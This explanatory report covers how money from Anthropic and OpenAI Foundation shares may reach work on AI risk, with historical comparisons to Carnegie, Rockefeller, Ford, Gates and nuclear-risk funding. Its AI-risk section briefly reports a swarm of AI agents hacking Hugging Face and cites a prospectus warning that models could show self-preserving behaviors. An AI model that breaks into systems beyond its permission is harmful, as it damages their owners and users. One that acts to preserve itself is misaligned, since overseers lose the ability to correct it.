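# Directing large philanthropic funds at AI risk: the third wave of American philanthropy and its grantmaking problems

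## What the third wave is and how money reaches work on AI risk

The third wave of American philanthropy is the charitable giving that many observers expect from the owners of artificial intelligence (AI) companies from 2026 onwards. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, named it in her essay *The third wave of American philanthropy*, published online on 19 May 2026. In her account, the first two waves came from industrial and software fortunes. The new donors are mainly the founders and staff of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and a foundation that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Some of their money will probably go to work on the dangers of AI.

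Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors paid $83 a share in the initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' stock options and restricted shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to an Associated Press report on KSL, a Utah news site. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, and when employees pledge shares to charity, the company adds shares of its own. Together these promises cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

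Six months before the listing, Ransohoff argued that hundreds of billions of dollars in charitable assets would soon become available, enough by her rough calculation for $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year. She wrote that the donors wanted to spend it fast, above all on getting the world safely through the arrival of advanced AI, but that the organisations that could use such sums did not exist at anything like that scale.

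The essay drew wide attention. In July, two people with long experience of philanthropy discussed it at an event that Asterisk magazine hosted and wrote up as *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on AI risk, found Ransohoff's figures reasonable as orders of magnitude. But he thought the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single estimate suggests, because so much depends on the share prices of two volatile companies. He also called the essay "a distinctly Silicon Valley document" and saw more continuity with earlier giving than she did. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, thought the essay should have mentioned government, whose budgets are far larger than even these fortunes and which usually has to take over a successful project for it to reach everyone. Coefficient Giving may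 receive some of the new money and also funds Asterisk, so Berger's doubts about the estimate carry more weight than his praise for the essay.

### AI risk, AI safety and AI governance

AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes large-scale harm. People could lose control of AI systems or misuse them, or the systems could damage institutions such as elections and labour markets. A small-scale example occurred in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The AI developer Anthropic has warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its IPO prospectus has about 80 pages of risk factors. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, by Sultan and Shah, reports that one of these risks is that the company's models could show "self-preserving behaviors". Companies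 list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how likely any one risk is.

AI safety is technical work to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to test whether they do. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyse it. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds, most recently with a $36 million grant in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

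AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and policies that steer AI. Governance work includes campaigning for limits on the export of advanced computer chips. Anthropic supports tighter export controls on these chips and the equipment for making them, and it has donated to a group called Public First Action to draw more attention to the debate on AI policy. The controls would also hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors. Governance work often helps or harms the commercial interests of the companies whose shares fund it.

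In his interview with Smith, Berger argued that charity should pay for this work because governments move too slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. Several governments, including those of the United States and Britain, have set up AI safety institutes, but he said these have struggled to keep their staff. Charities can fund the training of experts in the meantime, and regulators can hire them later. He was certain that groups like Redwood would not exist without charitable funding. Berger is defending his own organisation's record, but in the Redwood case a company in trouble did turn to expertise that a charitable funder had paid for years earlier.

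### From a founder's share to a researcher's salary

Redwood's grant shows the whole route on a smaller scale. Dustin Moskovitz made a fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and he and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the money that Coefficient Giving has given away. Coefficient is a grantmaker, an organisation or person that chooses which projects get a donor's money. It chose Redwood as a grantee, and Redwood can use the grant to pay researchers. Money from an Anthropic founder would take a similar route, from shares to a charitable vehicle, then to a grantmaker, then to a grantee.

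#### The share

The money starts as Anthropic stock, so its value changes daily. Stock worth $1 at the IPO price was worth $1.17 at the end of the first trading day, 89 cents on 25 November and $1.28 on 30 November, based on prices in finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). The shares first fell below the IPO price five days after the listing (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). Any dollar figure for what the founders have promised therefore depends on the share price on the day it was calculated.

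A founder must also be free to sell or transfer the share. A lock-up is the period after a listing in which insiders may not sell or transfer most of their shares, and Anthropic's ends in stages. Up to about 1.6 billion shares could be released in the first 76 days, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, but this early release covers employees, officers and certain other holders, not the founders. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the IPO itself, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares brought in about $1.9 billion, so the founders have some cash they could give now.

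Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before the sale goes through. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

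The founders can also withdraw their pledges, which are voluntary, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* pointed out. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* calls the expected sums speculative for much the same reason: nobody knows whether founders and employees will honour promises they made before the shares had a market price.

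#### The charitable vehicle

A donor who does go ahead has a tax reason to give the share itself and not the cash from selling it, because a gift of stock that has risen in value escapes capital gains tax. The share usually goes into a charitable vehicle, a legal body that holds money until someone decides how to use it. Two kinds matter most for individual donors:

- A private foundation is a US charity that one or a few donors fund. The law requires it to pay out about 5% of its assets a year.
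- A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account at a public charity. The donor gets the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later, with no yearly minimum.

The dollar can stay in either of them for a long time. Reich objects especially to DAFs, because the organisations that run them earn fees on the money they hold and so have a reason to keep it. Berger is less worried, and put the average DAF payout rate, the share of assets granted each year, at around 20%. Reich accepted a figure of 15% to 20%, but noted that the industry publishes no figures for individual accounts. The average could be high even if many accounts pay out nothing.

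The OpenAI Foundation already owns its 26% of OpenAI, so this money does not depend on a founder keeping a promise. But OpenAI is not yet publicly traded and is reportedly considering a listing in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, if stockholders approve it. The payout rule for private foundations does not apply to an ordinary company of this kind. Anthropic announced the fund in October and said details of its governance would follow in the coming months.

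#### The grantmaker

Founders can choose recipients themselves, hire staff to do it, or give the money to an existing grantmaker. Giving money to another grantmaker, or to chosen individuals who then select the final recipients, is called regranting. All of these options are limited by grantmaking capacity, meaning the staff, knowledge and procedures needed to choose, pay and follow up on grants. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." Coefficient Giving, with about 180 staff, is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, a small part of what Ransohoff expects donors to want to spend each year.

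At this point money can also go to causes other than AI risk. Coefficient Giving spends heavily on global health and animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation works on AI resilience, but it has also hired one of Berger's former colleagues to lead its funding of AI for preventing and treating disease. Anthropic says its fund might, for example, donate to nonprofits, make payments to particular groups of people, or help with the effects of AI on jobs. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so the fund can't pay for some AI governance work. The total for AI risk is therefore different from the total for the third wave, and may be much smaller.

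#### The grantee

The last step depends on absorptive capacity, which is how much money the people and organisations in a field can use well in a given time. A grantee can use a grant to hire a researcher only if it can find a suitable candidate and someone to supervise the work. Most of the organisations that Ransohoff's donors admire are small. She calculates that $50 billion a year would pay for 5,000 think tanks the size of the Institute for Progress.

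Even a charity whose work looks about as easy to expand as any can face obstacles to rapid growth. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, which need mobile phones to receive it, so the charity has spent months looking for such obstacles and has raised investment for a larger supply of phones. Research groups have a harder version of this problem because they need experienced AI safety researchers, who can't be ordered from a supplier as phones can.

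### What the new donors are said to believe

How much of the money gets through depends in part on what the donors want. Ransohoff ascribes three beliefs to them. They think AI is reshaping civilisation, so the next few years matter far more than usual. They also think that speed matters, and that traditional philanthropic organisations and their staff are not suited to the work because it needs the talent and pace of a technology company. Ransohoff offered this as a sketch rather than a survey, and warned that it was bound to be imperfect because the funders differ and their views will change.

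The few available figures on Anthropic's staff suggest a varied group. About half of the employees take part in the equity match, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Far fewer have made the kind of public commitment common in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Dagens PS, citing the Financial Times, counted just over 60 current and former employees who had promised at least 10% of their income through the EA-linked group Giving What We Can, equal to little more than 1% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. People can hold EA views without signing the pledge, but it would be unwise to assume that the employees as a group share the founders' priorities.

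Reich observed that people who expect AI to bring either catastrophe or abundance within ten or twenty years have good reason to give now, since money may do less good afterwards. The historian Benjamin Soskis, of the Urban Institute, also expects more urgency from this group than from earlier tech donors. But he told the Associated Press that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". According to Reich, even wealthy people have tended to give at a steady 1% or 1.5% a year, compared with the 10% in Ransohoff's calculation. The two rates may measure different things. Hers applies to money already set aside for charity, while his appears to describe the share of their whole wealth that rich people give. If so, both could be right, and the greatest loss would come from wealth that is never set aside for charity.

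The low opinion of traditional philanthropy matches what Reich has heard in about 15 years of occasional contact with wealthy people in Silicon Valley. They want their giving to be highly effective, and they prefer a spend-down, a plan to give away all the money by a set date, to a foundation that lasts forever. They dread having a thousand employees and a building that fills a city block in New York. Reich thinks a donor can usually have two of these three things: effectiveness, a spend-down and a small staff. He noted that the Gates Foundation also meant to stay lean, but now employs one or two thousand people. Berger saw no need to rethink all of philanthropy from first principles, since plenty of existing work could appeal to these donors.

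## What earlier American foundations did with sudden wealth

Ransohoff divides American philanthropy into three waves: the first from about 1880 to 1930, the second from about 1990 to 2020, and the third from 2026 onwards. This leaves out the sixty years between the first two, when the Ford Foundation suddenly became the largest in the country. Ford is one of the closest comparisons with the new AI fortunes, because its wealth consisted of shares in a single company that was about to go public.

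Observers have also predicted waves of giving before. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) describes similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott, and predicts that the AI money will change less than its admirers think.

The table compares the main cases. The values in 2026 dollars are rough conversions based on consumer prices.

| Case | Time from fortune to large grants | Sum at the time | In 2026 dollars |
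|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie's libraries | Under a year: company sale and $5.2 million gift to New York, both 1901 | $56 million, 1881–1917 | $2 billion |
| Rockefeller Foundation | 18 years: retirement 1895, foundation 1913 | $183 million, 1913–1919 | $5 billion |
| Ford Foundation's bulk grants | 8 years: Henry Ford's death 1947, grants 1955 | $500 million | $6 billion |
| Bill Gates's first large vaccine grant | 13 years: Microsoft listing 1986, grant 1999 | $750 million | $1.5 billion |
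| Buffett's gift to the Gates Foundation | Several decades | $31 billion pledged, 2006 | $50 billion |
| Zuckerberg's gift to Newark | None: gift 2010, Facebook listing 2012 | $100 million | $150 million |

Conversions of this kind understate the early fortunes, because the economy was smaller too. Carnegie sold his steel company for the equivalent of about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), according to Richardson's *The Gifts We Share* (2025), a lecture by the president of the foundation Carnegie set up in 1911. The $370 billion in charitable assets that Ransohoff counted in May 2026 is a little over 1% of GDP today, so by this measure the AI money is very large but has a precedent.

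### Carnegie's libraries

Twelve years before he sold his company, Andrew Carnegie explained in *The Gospel of Wealth* (1889) how he meant to use his fortune. He considered three ways to dispose of great wealth: leave it to the family, leave it to the public at death, or give it away while alive. He rejected the first because he thought large inheritances usually harm the heirs. He rejected the second because bequests often miss their purpose, and gave the example of Samuel Tilden, whose $5 million bequest for a free library in New York had been contested in court. He argued that using money well takes as much ability as making it, so the person who made it should do the work. He also favoured heavy taxes on estates to push rich people into giving sooner.

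The argument assumes that a rich donor knows better than the people he wants to help. Carnegie thought poor people would waste much of the money if they got it in small sums, even as wages. Richardson calls this a self-justifying philosophy because it let Carnegie give workers a library while opposing higher pay and stronger rights for them.

Carnegie and his foundation spent about $56 million on 2,509 public libraries, 1,681 of them in the United States, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Carnegie Libraries Across America*. He started by giving six communities 14 expensive buildings between 1886 and 1896, with swimming pools and other facilities as well as books, according to Copp's *Carnegie Libraries*, a teaching guide for the National Park Service. After 1896 he offered plainer buildings to any town that met his conditions, and about 1,400 American towns got one. More than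 half of these grants were under $10,000.

The process needed very few staff. A town wrote to Carnegie's secretary, James Bertram, who sent back a form with questions about its population, its existing library, its finances and the tax it would levy. The town council then had to pass a resolution promising a site and an annual library budget of at least 10% of the gift. This condition screened out towns that did not want a library enough to pay to run one, so Bertram did not have to judge this himself.

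Some towns objected to Carnegie as a donor. In 1892 a strike at his Homestead steel plant led to deadly fighting between workers and hired detectives, and critics pointed out that steelworkers' hours left them no time to read. In Pennsylvania, 20 of the 46 local governments that Carnegie approached in the 1890s turned him down, according to NonProfit PRO. Most towns that considered applying for a library grant still applied.

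The programme's main weakness was staffing. In the middle of the First World War, the foundation sent the economist Alvin Johnson to inspect the libraries. He visited about 100 and found that many gave poor service because they had no trained librarians. Copp presents Johnson's report as the reason the building grants ended. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Andrew Carnegie's Library Legacy* (2025) instead attributes their end in 1917 to wartime shortages of materials and workers. The foundation did not begin a programme to strengthen the profession until 1926, more than forty years after Carnegie's first gift of a library. That programme ran for ten years, had a budget of $5 million, and included the first graduate school for librarians. Donors who can buy computers or offices for AI research much faster than they can train researchers could repeat this mistake.

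### Rockefeller's advisers and the hookworm campaign

AI founders may soon face a problem that John D. Rockefeller had by 1891. He was spending more time and energy checking requests for money than running his business, and it was damaging his health, according to *The Memoirs Of Frederick T. Gates*. Gates, a Baptist minister and no relation of Bill Gates, took over the work that September. He later warned Rockefeller that the fortune was "rolling up like an avalanche" and that he had to give it away faster, according to American Heritage.

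Gates replaced scattered gifts with what he called wholesale philanthropy. Rockefeller would fund a few large institutions, with professional staff and independent boards, to look for the causes of social problems. The first were a medical research institute in 1901 and the General Education Board, for schools in the South, in 1903. The Rockefeller Foundation followed in 1913 and received $182.8 million in its first six years. Despite two decades of preparation, the foundation gave to so many causes in its first four years that the grants had no clear theme, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Precursors to a New Philanthropy, 1892-1913*. The foundation also spent $22.5 million on war relief, although its founders had meant to avoid relief work.

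The hookworm campaign is the best-documented success of the period, though it did not eradicate the disease. Hookworms are parasites that enter the body through bare feet and cause anaemia and exhaustion, and about 40% of Southerners had them. Charles Stiles, a government zoologist, had urged action against the disease for years with little result. Within months of Stiles's meeting with Gates, Rockefeller had promised $1 million over five years, according to Facing South. He named the new body the Rockefeller Sanitary Commission for the Eradication of Hookworm Disease.

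Gates and his colleagues chose hookworm, though other diseases killed far more people, partly because treatment was cheap and worked within a day. *How the Struggle for Public Health in the Jim Crow South* adds that hookworm was already famous as the "germ of laziness", so a campaign could win national sympathy quickly. The toilets that stopped hookworm would also reduce deadlier infections.

The commission chose Wickliffe Rose, a mild-mannered philosophy professor from the South, as its director over Stiles, who kept offending doctors and parents. Rose hired young Southern doctors who could work full time. They took microscopes to county fairs, tested people on the spot and showed the crowd the worm eggs. When the work began, only four of twelve Southern states had a health board with any real power or budget. Most of the commission's budget went to helping counties hire their own health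 officers.

In five years the campaign examined nearly 1.5 million people, according to Empire ADC's *Rose, Wickliffe*. Its count of cures is much less reliable, because staff often counted everyone given medicine and rarely checked whether they had taken it. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, writes that the campaign nearly eliminated hookworm in the South. The Rockefeller Archive Center is more cautious, stating that the campaign never eradicated the disease and that its leaders privately never expected to. *The Hookworm Blues* (Sanders and Goraleski, 2017) describes a study of 24 households in rural Alabama in which about a third of 55 samples tested positive. That result rules out eradication, though the sample is far too small to estimate how common the disease still is.

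The lasting result was a public health service. By 1939 more than 1,370 American counties had a full-time health director, up from a handful thirty years earlier, and the federal government had begun to pay for rural health units. The Rockefeller Foundation had spent about $2.7 million on this work. The New Deal and other causes also contributed to the growth of county health services, but governments did take over the work, as Rose had planned from early on.

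### The Flexner report and Black medical schools

The reform of American medical schools shows how philanthropy can achieve its aims and still do lasting harm. In 1910 the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching published a survey of North American medical schools by the educator Abraham Flexner. Many schools were businesses without laboratories or university links, and Flexner recommended closing most of them. The General Education Board later hired him and helped fund most of the country's leading medical schools between 1913 and 1929. These grants helped create the modern research and teaching hospital.

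In 1910, there were seven medical schools for Black students. Flexner recommended keeping only Howard and Meharry, and wrote that the other five were "in no position to make any contribution of value" (quoted in *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors*). All five had closed by 1923. At the time, most other medical schools admitted few or no Black students.

Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the loss in *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates*. They took the average number of graduates at each of the five closed schools, which ranged from about 3 to 11 a year, and assumed that each school would have grown as surviving Black medical schools did. In one version, annual graduates rise by 0.9 each year, the combined rate at Howard and Meharry since 1930, and in the other by 1.3, the rate at Morehouse, a newer school. Growth stops at 100 graduates a year. By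 2019, the five schools would have trained about 27,800 more doctors at the slower rate and 35,300 at the faster one.

Both figures probably overstate how many doctors were lost because of Flexner's report. The closed schools were short of money and students, and enrolment had begun to fall in 1906, when medical schools started to require a high school diploma. Campbell and colleagues therefore also estimated the loss from only the two schools that were still open in 1912, which came to 10,600 to 13,400 doctors. Even the lower estimate is a large loss for a group that made up less than 8% of American physicians in 2019. The reformers raised standards without paying for the weaker schools to meet them, and the patients those doctors would have treated had no say in the decision.

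### The Rockefeller charter and the Walsh Commission

Rockefeller wanted Congress to charter his foundation, and a senator introduced a bill in March 1910. The timing was poor because the government was suing to break up his company, Standard Oil. Attorney General George Wickersham called the plan "an indefinite scheme for perpetuating vast wealth". Some opponents thought the foundation was a trick to distract from Rockefeller's business methods, while others feared it would grow strong enough to rival the federal government, according to HistPhil's *Philanthropy and the quest for Civic Competence* (2015).

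Over the next three years, Rockefeller's advisers offered concessions. They agreed to cap the foundation's assets at $100 million, to let senior public officials veto new trustees, and to allow Congress to wind the foundation up eventually. The Senate still did not pass the bill. In May 1913, New York State granted a charter with little trouble and without the limits the advisers had offered Congress.

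A second attack came from the Commission on Industrial Relations, often called the Walsh Commission after its chairman, the labour lawyer Frank Walsh. Congress had created it in August 1912 to study working conditions. In April 1914, during a strike at a Colorado coal company that the Rockefellers controlled, militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of strikers' families at Ludlow, and about twenty people died. The Rockefeller Foundation then hired Mackenzie King, a future prime minister of Canada, to study labour relations while he also advised the family on the strike. In 1915 Walsh questioned John D. Rockefeller Jr. about the Ludlow attack and King's hiring.

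The staff report, which Walsh and three other commissioners signed, argued that the men who controlled American industry were extending that control to education and social services through their foundations. It recommended that the government regulate or close the Rockefeller Foundation, according to The Nation's *The Future of Philanthropy*. The nine commissioners could not agree on a single report, and Congress did not act on the proposal. But the foundation stopped doing its own research on labour disputes and kept mainly to medicine and public health, where few people objected to its work.

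The historian Peter Dobkin Hall argued in *Philanthropy, the Nonprofit Sector & the Democratic Dilemma* (2013) that philanthropy creates a permanent conflict. Citizens have a right to spend money on causes they believe in, but this lets rich minorities outweigh the majority. The Ludlow case was worse, because the foundation was studying a dispute in which its founder's family was a party. Grants for AI policy research from people who own shares in AI companies raise the same difficulty.

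### The Ford Foundation's half-billion dollars

Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. For a decade it gave mostly to local causes in Michigan. Edsel (who died in 1943) and Henry (who died in 1947) left the foundation most of their shares in the Ford Motor Company. The bequests spared the family a huge estate tax, and because the shares carried no votes, the family kept control of the business. The foundation ended up with close to 90% of the company's stock and became the richest foundation in the world before it had a programme or the staff to run one.

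The trustees first paid for a study of what the foundation should do. In 1948 they asked Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer who had helped establish the RAND Corporation, to lead the study committee. His 1949 report recommended five fields: peace, democracy, the economy, education and the study of human behaviour. The committee favoured problems of human welfare over the medical and scientific research that earlier foundations had supported. The fields were so broad that they ruled out very little, and the trustees removed the foundation's first president under the new plan, Paul Hoffman, after about two years.

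In December 1955 the Ford Foundation announced grants of about $500 million in a single programme. About $210 million went to more than 600 private colleges and universities, $200 million to about 3,500 hospitals and $90 million to private medical schools. Staff set the amounts largely by formula. Each college received a sum related to its spending on teachers' pay. It had to invest the money for ten years and used the income to raise salaries. Each hospital received between $10,000 and $250,000, depending on its size, for improvements or extra services.

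The foundation chose bulk grants for several reasons. It had too few staff to examine thousands of proposals, and awarding grants by formula made this unnecessary. Dividends from Ford were piling up, and a 1950 tax law penalised foundations that held income too long. Two House committees had investigated foundations between 1952 and 1954, and members of the second had accused them of supporting subversive ideas. Grants to local hospitals and colleges were hard to attack and reached almost every congressional district. The foundation was also preparing to sell Ford shares to the public for the first time, which it did in January 1956 for more than $600 million. A large, popular gift just before the sale was good publicity for both the foundation and the company. It is hard to tell which reason mattered most, since they all favoured the same decision.

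The programme distributed the money quickly and without scandal, but its effects were modest. The average recipient got about $120,000, enough to help a college with its payroll but seldom enough to change what it did. Rose had taken the opposite approach in the 1920s, when he gave Rockefeller money for science to the strongest European institutions and called it "making the peaks higher". The Ford Foundation's best-known success also came from a more narrowly focused project. In 1960 it joined the Rockefeller Foundation in setting up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, whose new rice varieties greatly increased harvests in Asia.

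Bulk grants work only where thousands of competent recipients already exist. A donor could divide money by formula among universities or food banks today, but AI safety has no pool of recipients comparable to 3,500 hospitals.

### Gates, Buffett and two attempts to reform schools

Microsoft went public in 1986, but Bill Gates set up his first foundation only in 1994. His first very large grant, $750 million for children's vaccines, came in 1999. It helped launch Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries and has since helped immunise more than a billion children. As with hookworm, Gates picked a problem with a cheap treatment and results that people could count, and governments took over much of the cost. They now supply most of Gavi's money.

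In June 2006 the investor Warren Buffett promised the Gates Foundation, which was already making grants, shares in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, worth about $31 billion, in yearly instalments. He required the foundation, from 2009, to spend the full value of each instalment in addition to 5% of its own assets. With $30 billion in assets and an instalment of $1.6 billion, for example, it had to spend $1.5 billion plus $1.6 billion, or $3.1 billion, that year.

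That is about 10% of assets, the rate Ransohoff assumes for the AI donors. The endowment did not shrink that fast, though, because half of the money was new each year. The foundation's annual giving rose from about $1.5 billion in 2006 to about $3 billion in 2009, and its staff grew from a few hundred to more than 1,000 by 2012. Buffett hired nobody because he relied on an organisation that had already spent several years learning how to make large grants.

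#### Small schools

The foundation did less well in American education. From 2000 it spent heavily on small high schools, opening new ones and dividing large ones. In his annual letter for 2009, Bill Gates put the foundation's spending on high schools at more than $2 billion and admitted that many of the small schools had not raised achievement significantly. By then the foundation had moved on to teaching quality.

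In 2006 the statisticians Howard Wainer and Harris Zwerling argued that supporters of small schools had misread the evidence. Small schools were common among those with the best test results, but also among those with the worst, which is what chance alone would produce. If pupils' scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the average for a school of *n* pupils has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*. Averages at schools with 100 pupils therefore vary three times as much as at schools with 900, even if size has no effect on learning.

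Later evidence was more favourable to small schools. Many of the new small schools in New York City chose among applicants by lottery, and the research organisation MDRC compared the winners with the losers. Winners were about 9 percentage points more likely to graduate on time. The foundation had therefore expanded the idea on weak evidence, then dropped it before the best evidence on the version that worked was available.

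#### Newark

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, was 26 when he promised $100 million to improve public schools in Newark, New Jersey. He announced the gift on Oprah Winfrey's television show in September 2010, alongside the city's mayor, Cory Booker, and the state's governor, Chris Christie. Other donors matched it, bringing the total to about $200 million over five years. Many Newark parents and teachers first heard about the plan from television.

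*The Prize* (2015), by the journalist Dale Russakoff, traces how the money was spent. The largest shares went to a new contract for teachers, including back pay, and to expanding charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Consultants received more than $20 million. Zuckerberg had hoped to pay the best teachers much more and make weak ones easier to dismiss, but state law protected teachers by seniority and the legislature did not change that rule. Residents turned against the plan and in 2014 elected a mayor who had campaigned against it.

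The results were mixed, but better than the project's reputation. Economists at Harvard University found in 2017 that Newark pupils' progress in English, compared with that of similar pupils elsewhere in the state, fell at first but had risen above its starting point by 2016. They found no significant change in mathematics. Most of the gain in English came from pupils moving to better schools, including charter schools, rather than from improvement within schools. The $200 million was also small next to the district's ordinary budget of nearly $1 billion a year, and the donors needed the consent of the people who ran the rest of the system.

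### Foundations and the risk of nuclear war

The earlier philanthropic work closest in subject to AI risk was on nuclear weapons. Foundations tried to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened, in a field that governments controlled and where much of the information was secret.

Their best-known success came in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. The Carnegie Corporation had paid for a Harvard study of what might happen to the Soviet arsenal, and its president, David Hamburg, brought the researchers together with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. In November Congress passed the senators' plan to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. The programme deactivated more than 7,000 warheads and helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the weapons on their territory. Nunn and Lugar might have acted without the study, but the foundation had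 supported experts for years before politicians needed them, and it spent very little compared with the federal money that followed, at first up to $400 million a year.

Foundation funding for nuclear issues never grew large. In the late 2010s foundations spent roughly $50 million a year on the field worldwide. The largest funder was the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation in Chicago, which gave about $231 million between 2014 and 2020. In 2015 it made nuclear risk one of its "big bets", which were large, time-limited programmes with ambitious goals. The goal for this one was much tighter international control of the materials for making nuclear weapons. An outside evaluation later found no clear route to that goal. The foundation announced that it would leave the field and made its last grants by the end of 2023.

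The decision followed from how MacArthur had set up the programme. A big bet has to show progress within a few years, and relations between the nuclear powers were getting worse for reasons that no grantee could control. Evaluators also could not count the wars that the grants might have prevented. Yet having experts available may matter most when politics is going badly. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and threatened to use nuclear weapons while think tanks in Washington were looking for money to replace MacArthur's. Some other foundations stayed in the field, and Richardson lists nuclear security among the causes that Carnegie's foundation still supports.

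### What carries over to the AI fortunes

In the Asterisk discussion, Berger compared $40 billion a year to about five Gates Foundations and pointed out that donors have already built one. But the Gates Foundation took about 25 years to reach its present budget of $9 billion a year, and donors who want five of them within a few years have no precedent for that pace.

The clearest difference between AI philanthropy and these earlier efforts is urgency. Soskis told the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, that AI wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril" as well as promise. Rockefeller could spend two decades trying out smaller institutions before he created his foundation, and his health programme needed almost thirty years to become a normal part of county government. People who expect transformative AI within ten years can't plan on that schedule. They can still start quickly,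 as the hookworm campaign did, if someone like Stiles has already studied the problem and the donor can find a director like Rose. The donor in Newark also moved fast, but without the local knowledge or consent that Rose had carefully obtained.

The source of the money matters more for AI philanthropy than it did for most earlier foundations. The Ford Foundation depended on the car industry until it sold its last Ford shares in 1974, but it was not trying to make cars safer or slow their production. AI governance grants may reduce the value of the shares that fund them. Selling those shares early would weaken the financial tie, as selling did for Ford, but it would not remove the donors' loyalty to companies they had built.

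Work on AI risk also lacks an agreed measure of success. Carnegie could count libraries and Gavi can count vaccinated children, although even simple counts can mislead, as the hookworm "cures" did. For AI risk, as for nuclear war, the aim is to prevent a disaster, and a decade without one could mean that the grants worked or that the danger was never great. Funders can track nearer results, such as whether governments hire the experts whose training they paid for. They can also decide at the start what evidence would make them leave and how much notice their grantees would get, so that a field does not lose its people when one foundation changes its mind.

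## How work on AI risk has been funded so far

Elon Musk's $10 million gift in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, was very large at the time for work on AI risk. In 2026 philanthropic funders expect to give the field about $1.8 billion. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supplied most of the money in the years between. Two cryptocurrency fortunes, one in 2021 and one in 2022, could have made the field less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz, but neither did so for long.

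### Totals by funder

The most recent figures come from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who want to get or make grants. Most of the 2024 figures in the table come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which added up grants for research on the risks of advanced AI.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $64 million | $400 million | $1 billion |
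| Longview Philanthropy | about $30 million | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | – | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13 million | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | – | none | $20 million |
| Manifund | $1.5 million | $6 million | $6 million |
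| Future of Life Institute | $5 million | – | – |

The entries add up to about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting because funders give to each other. Two of the 2026 figures are especially uncertain. Longview's figure assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, when Longview's total since 2018 rose from $89 million to $266 million. The OpenAI Foundation's figure covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models.

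Estimates for 2024 differ even more. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a total of $111 million, including smaller sources. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropy for reducing climate risk, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for the latter. The $111 million total is certainly incomplete, because Coefficient alone reports committing $168 million that year.

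Even the 2026 total is small compared with the expected third wave. If a tenth of Ransohoff's lower figure of $37 billion a year went to AI risk, that would be $3.7 billion, about twice what all these funders expect to give in 2026.

### How one funder came to supply most of the money

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007. Tuna and Moskovitz started Good Ventures, a foundation, in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune. Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants in 2015, when few other large donors took the subject seriously.

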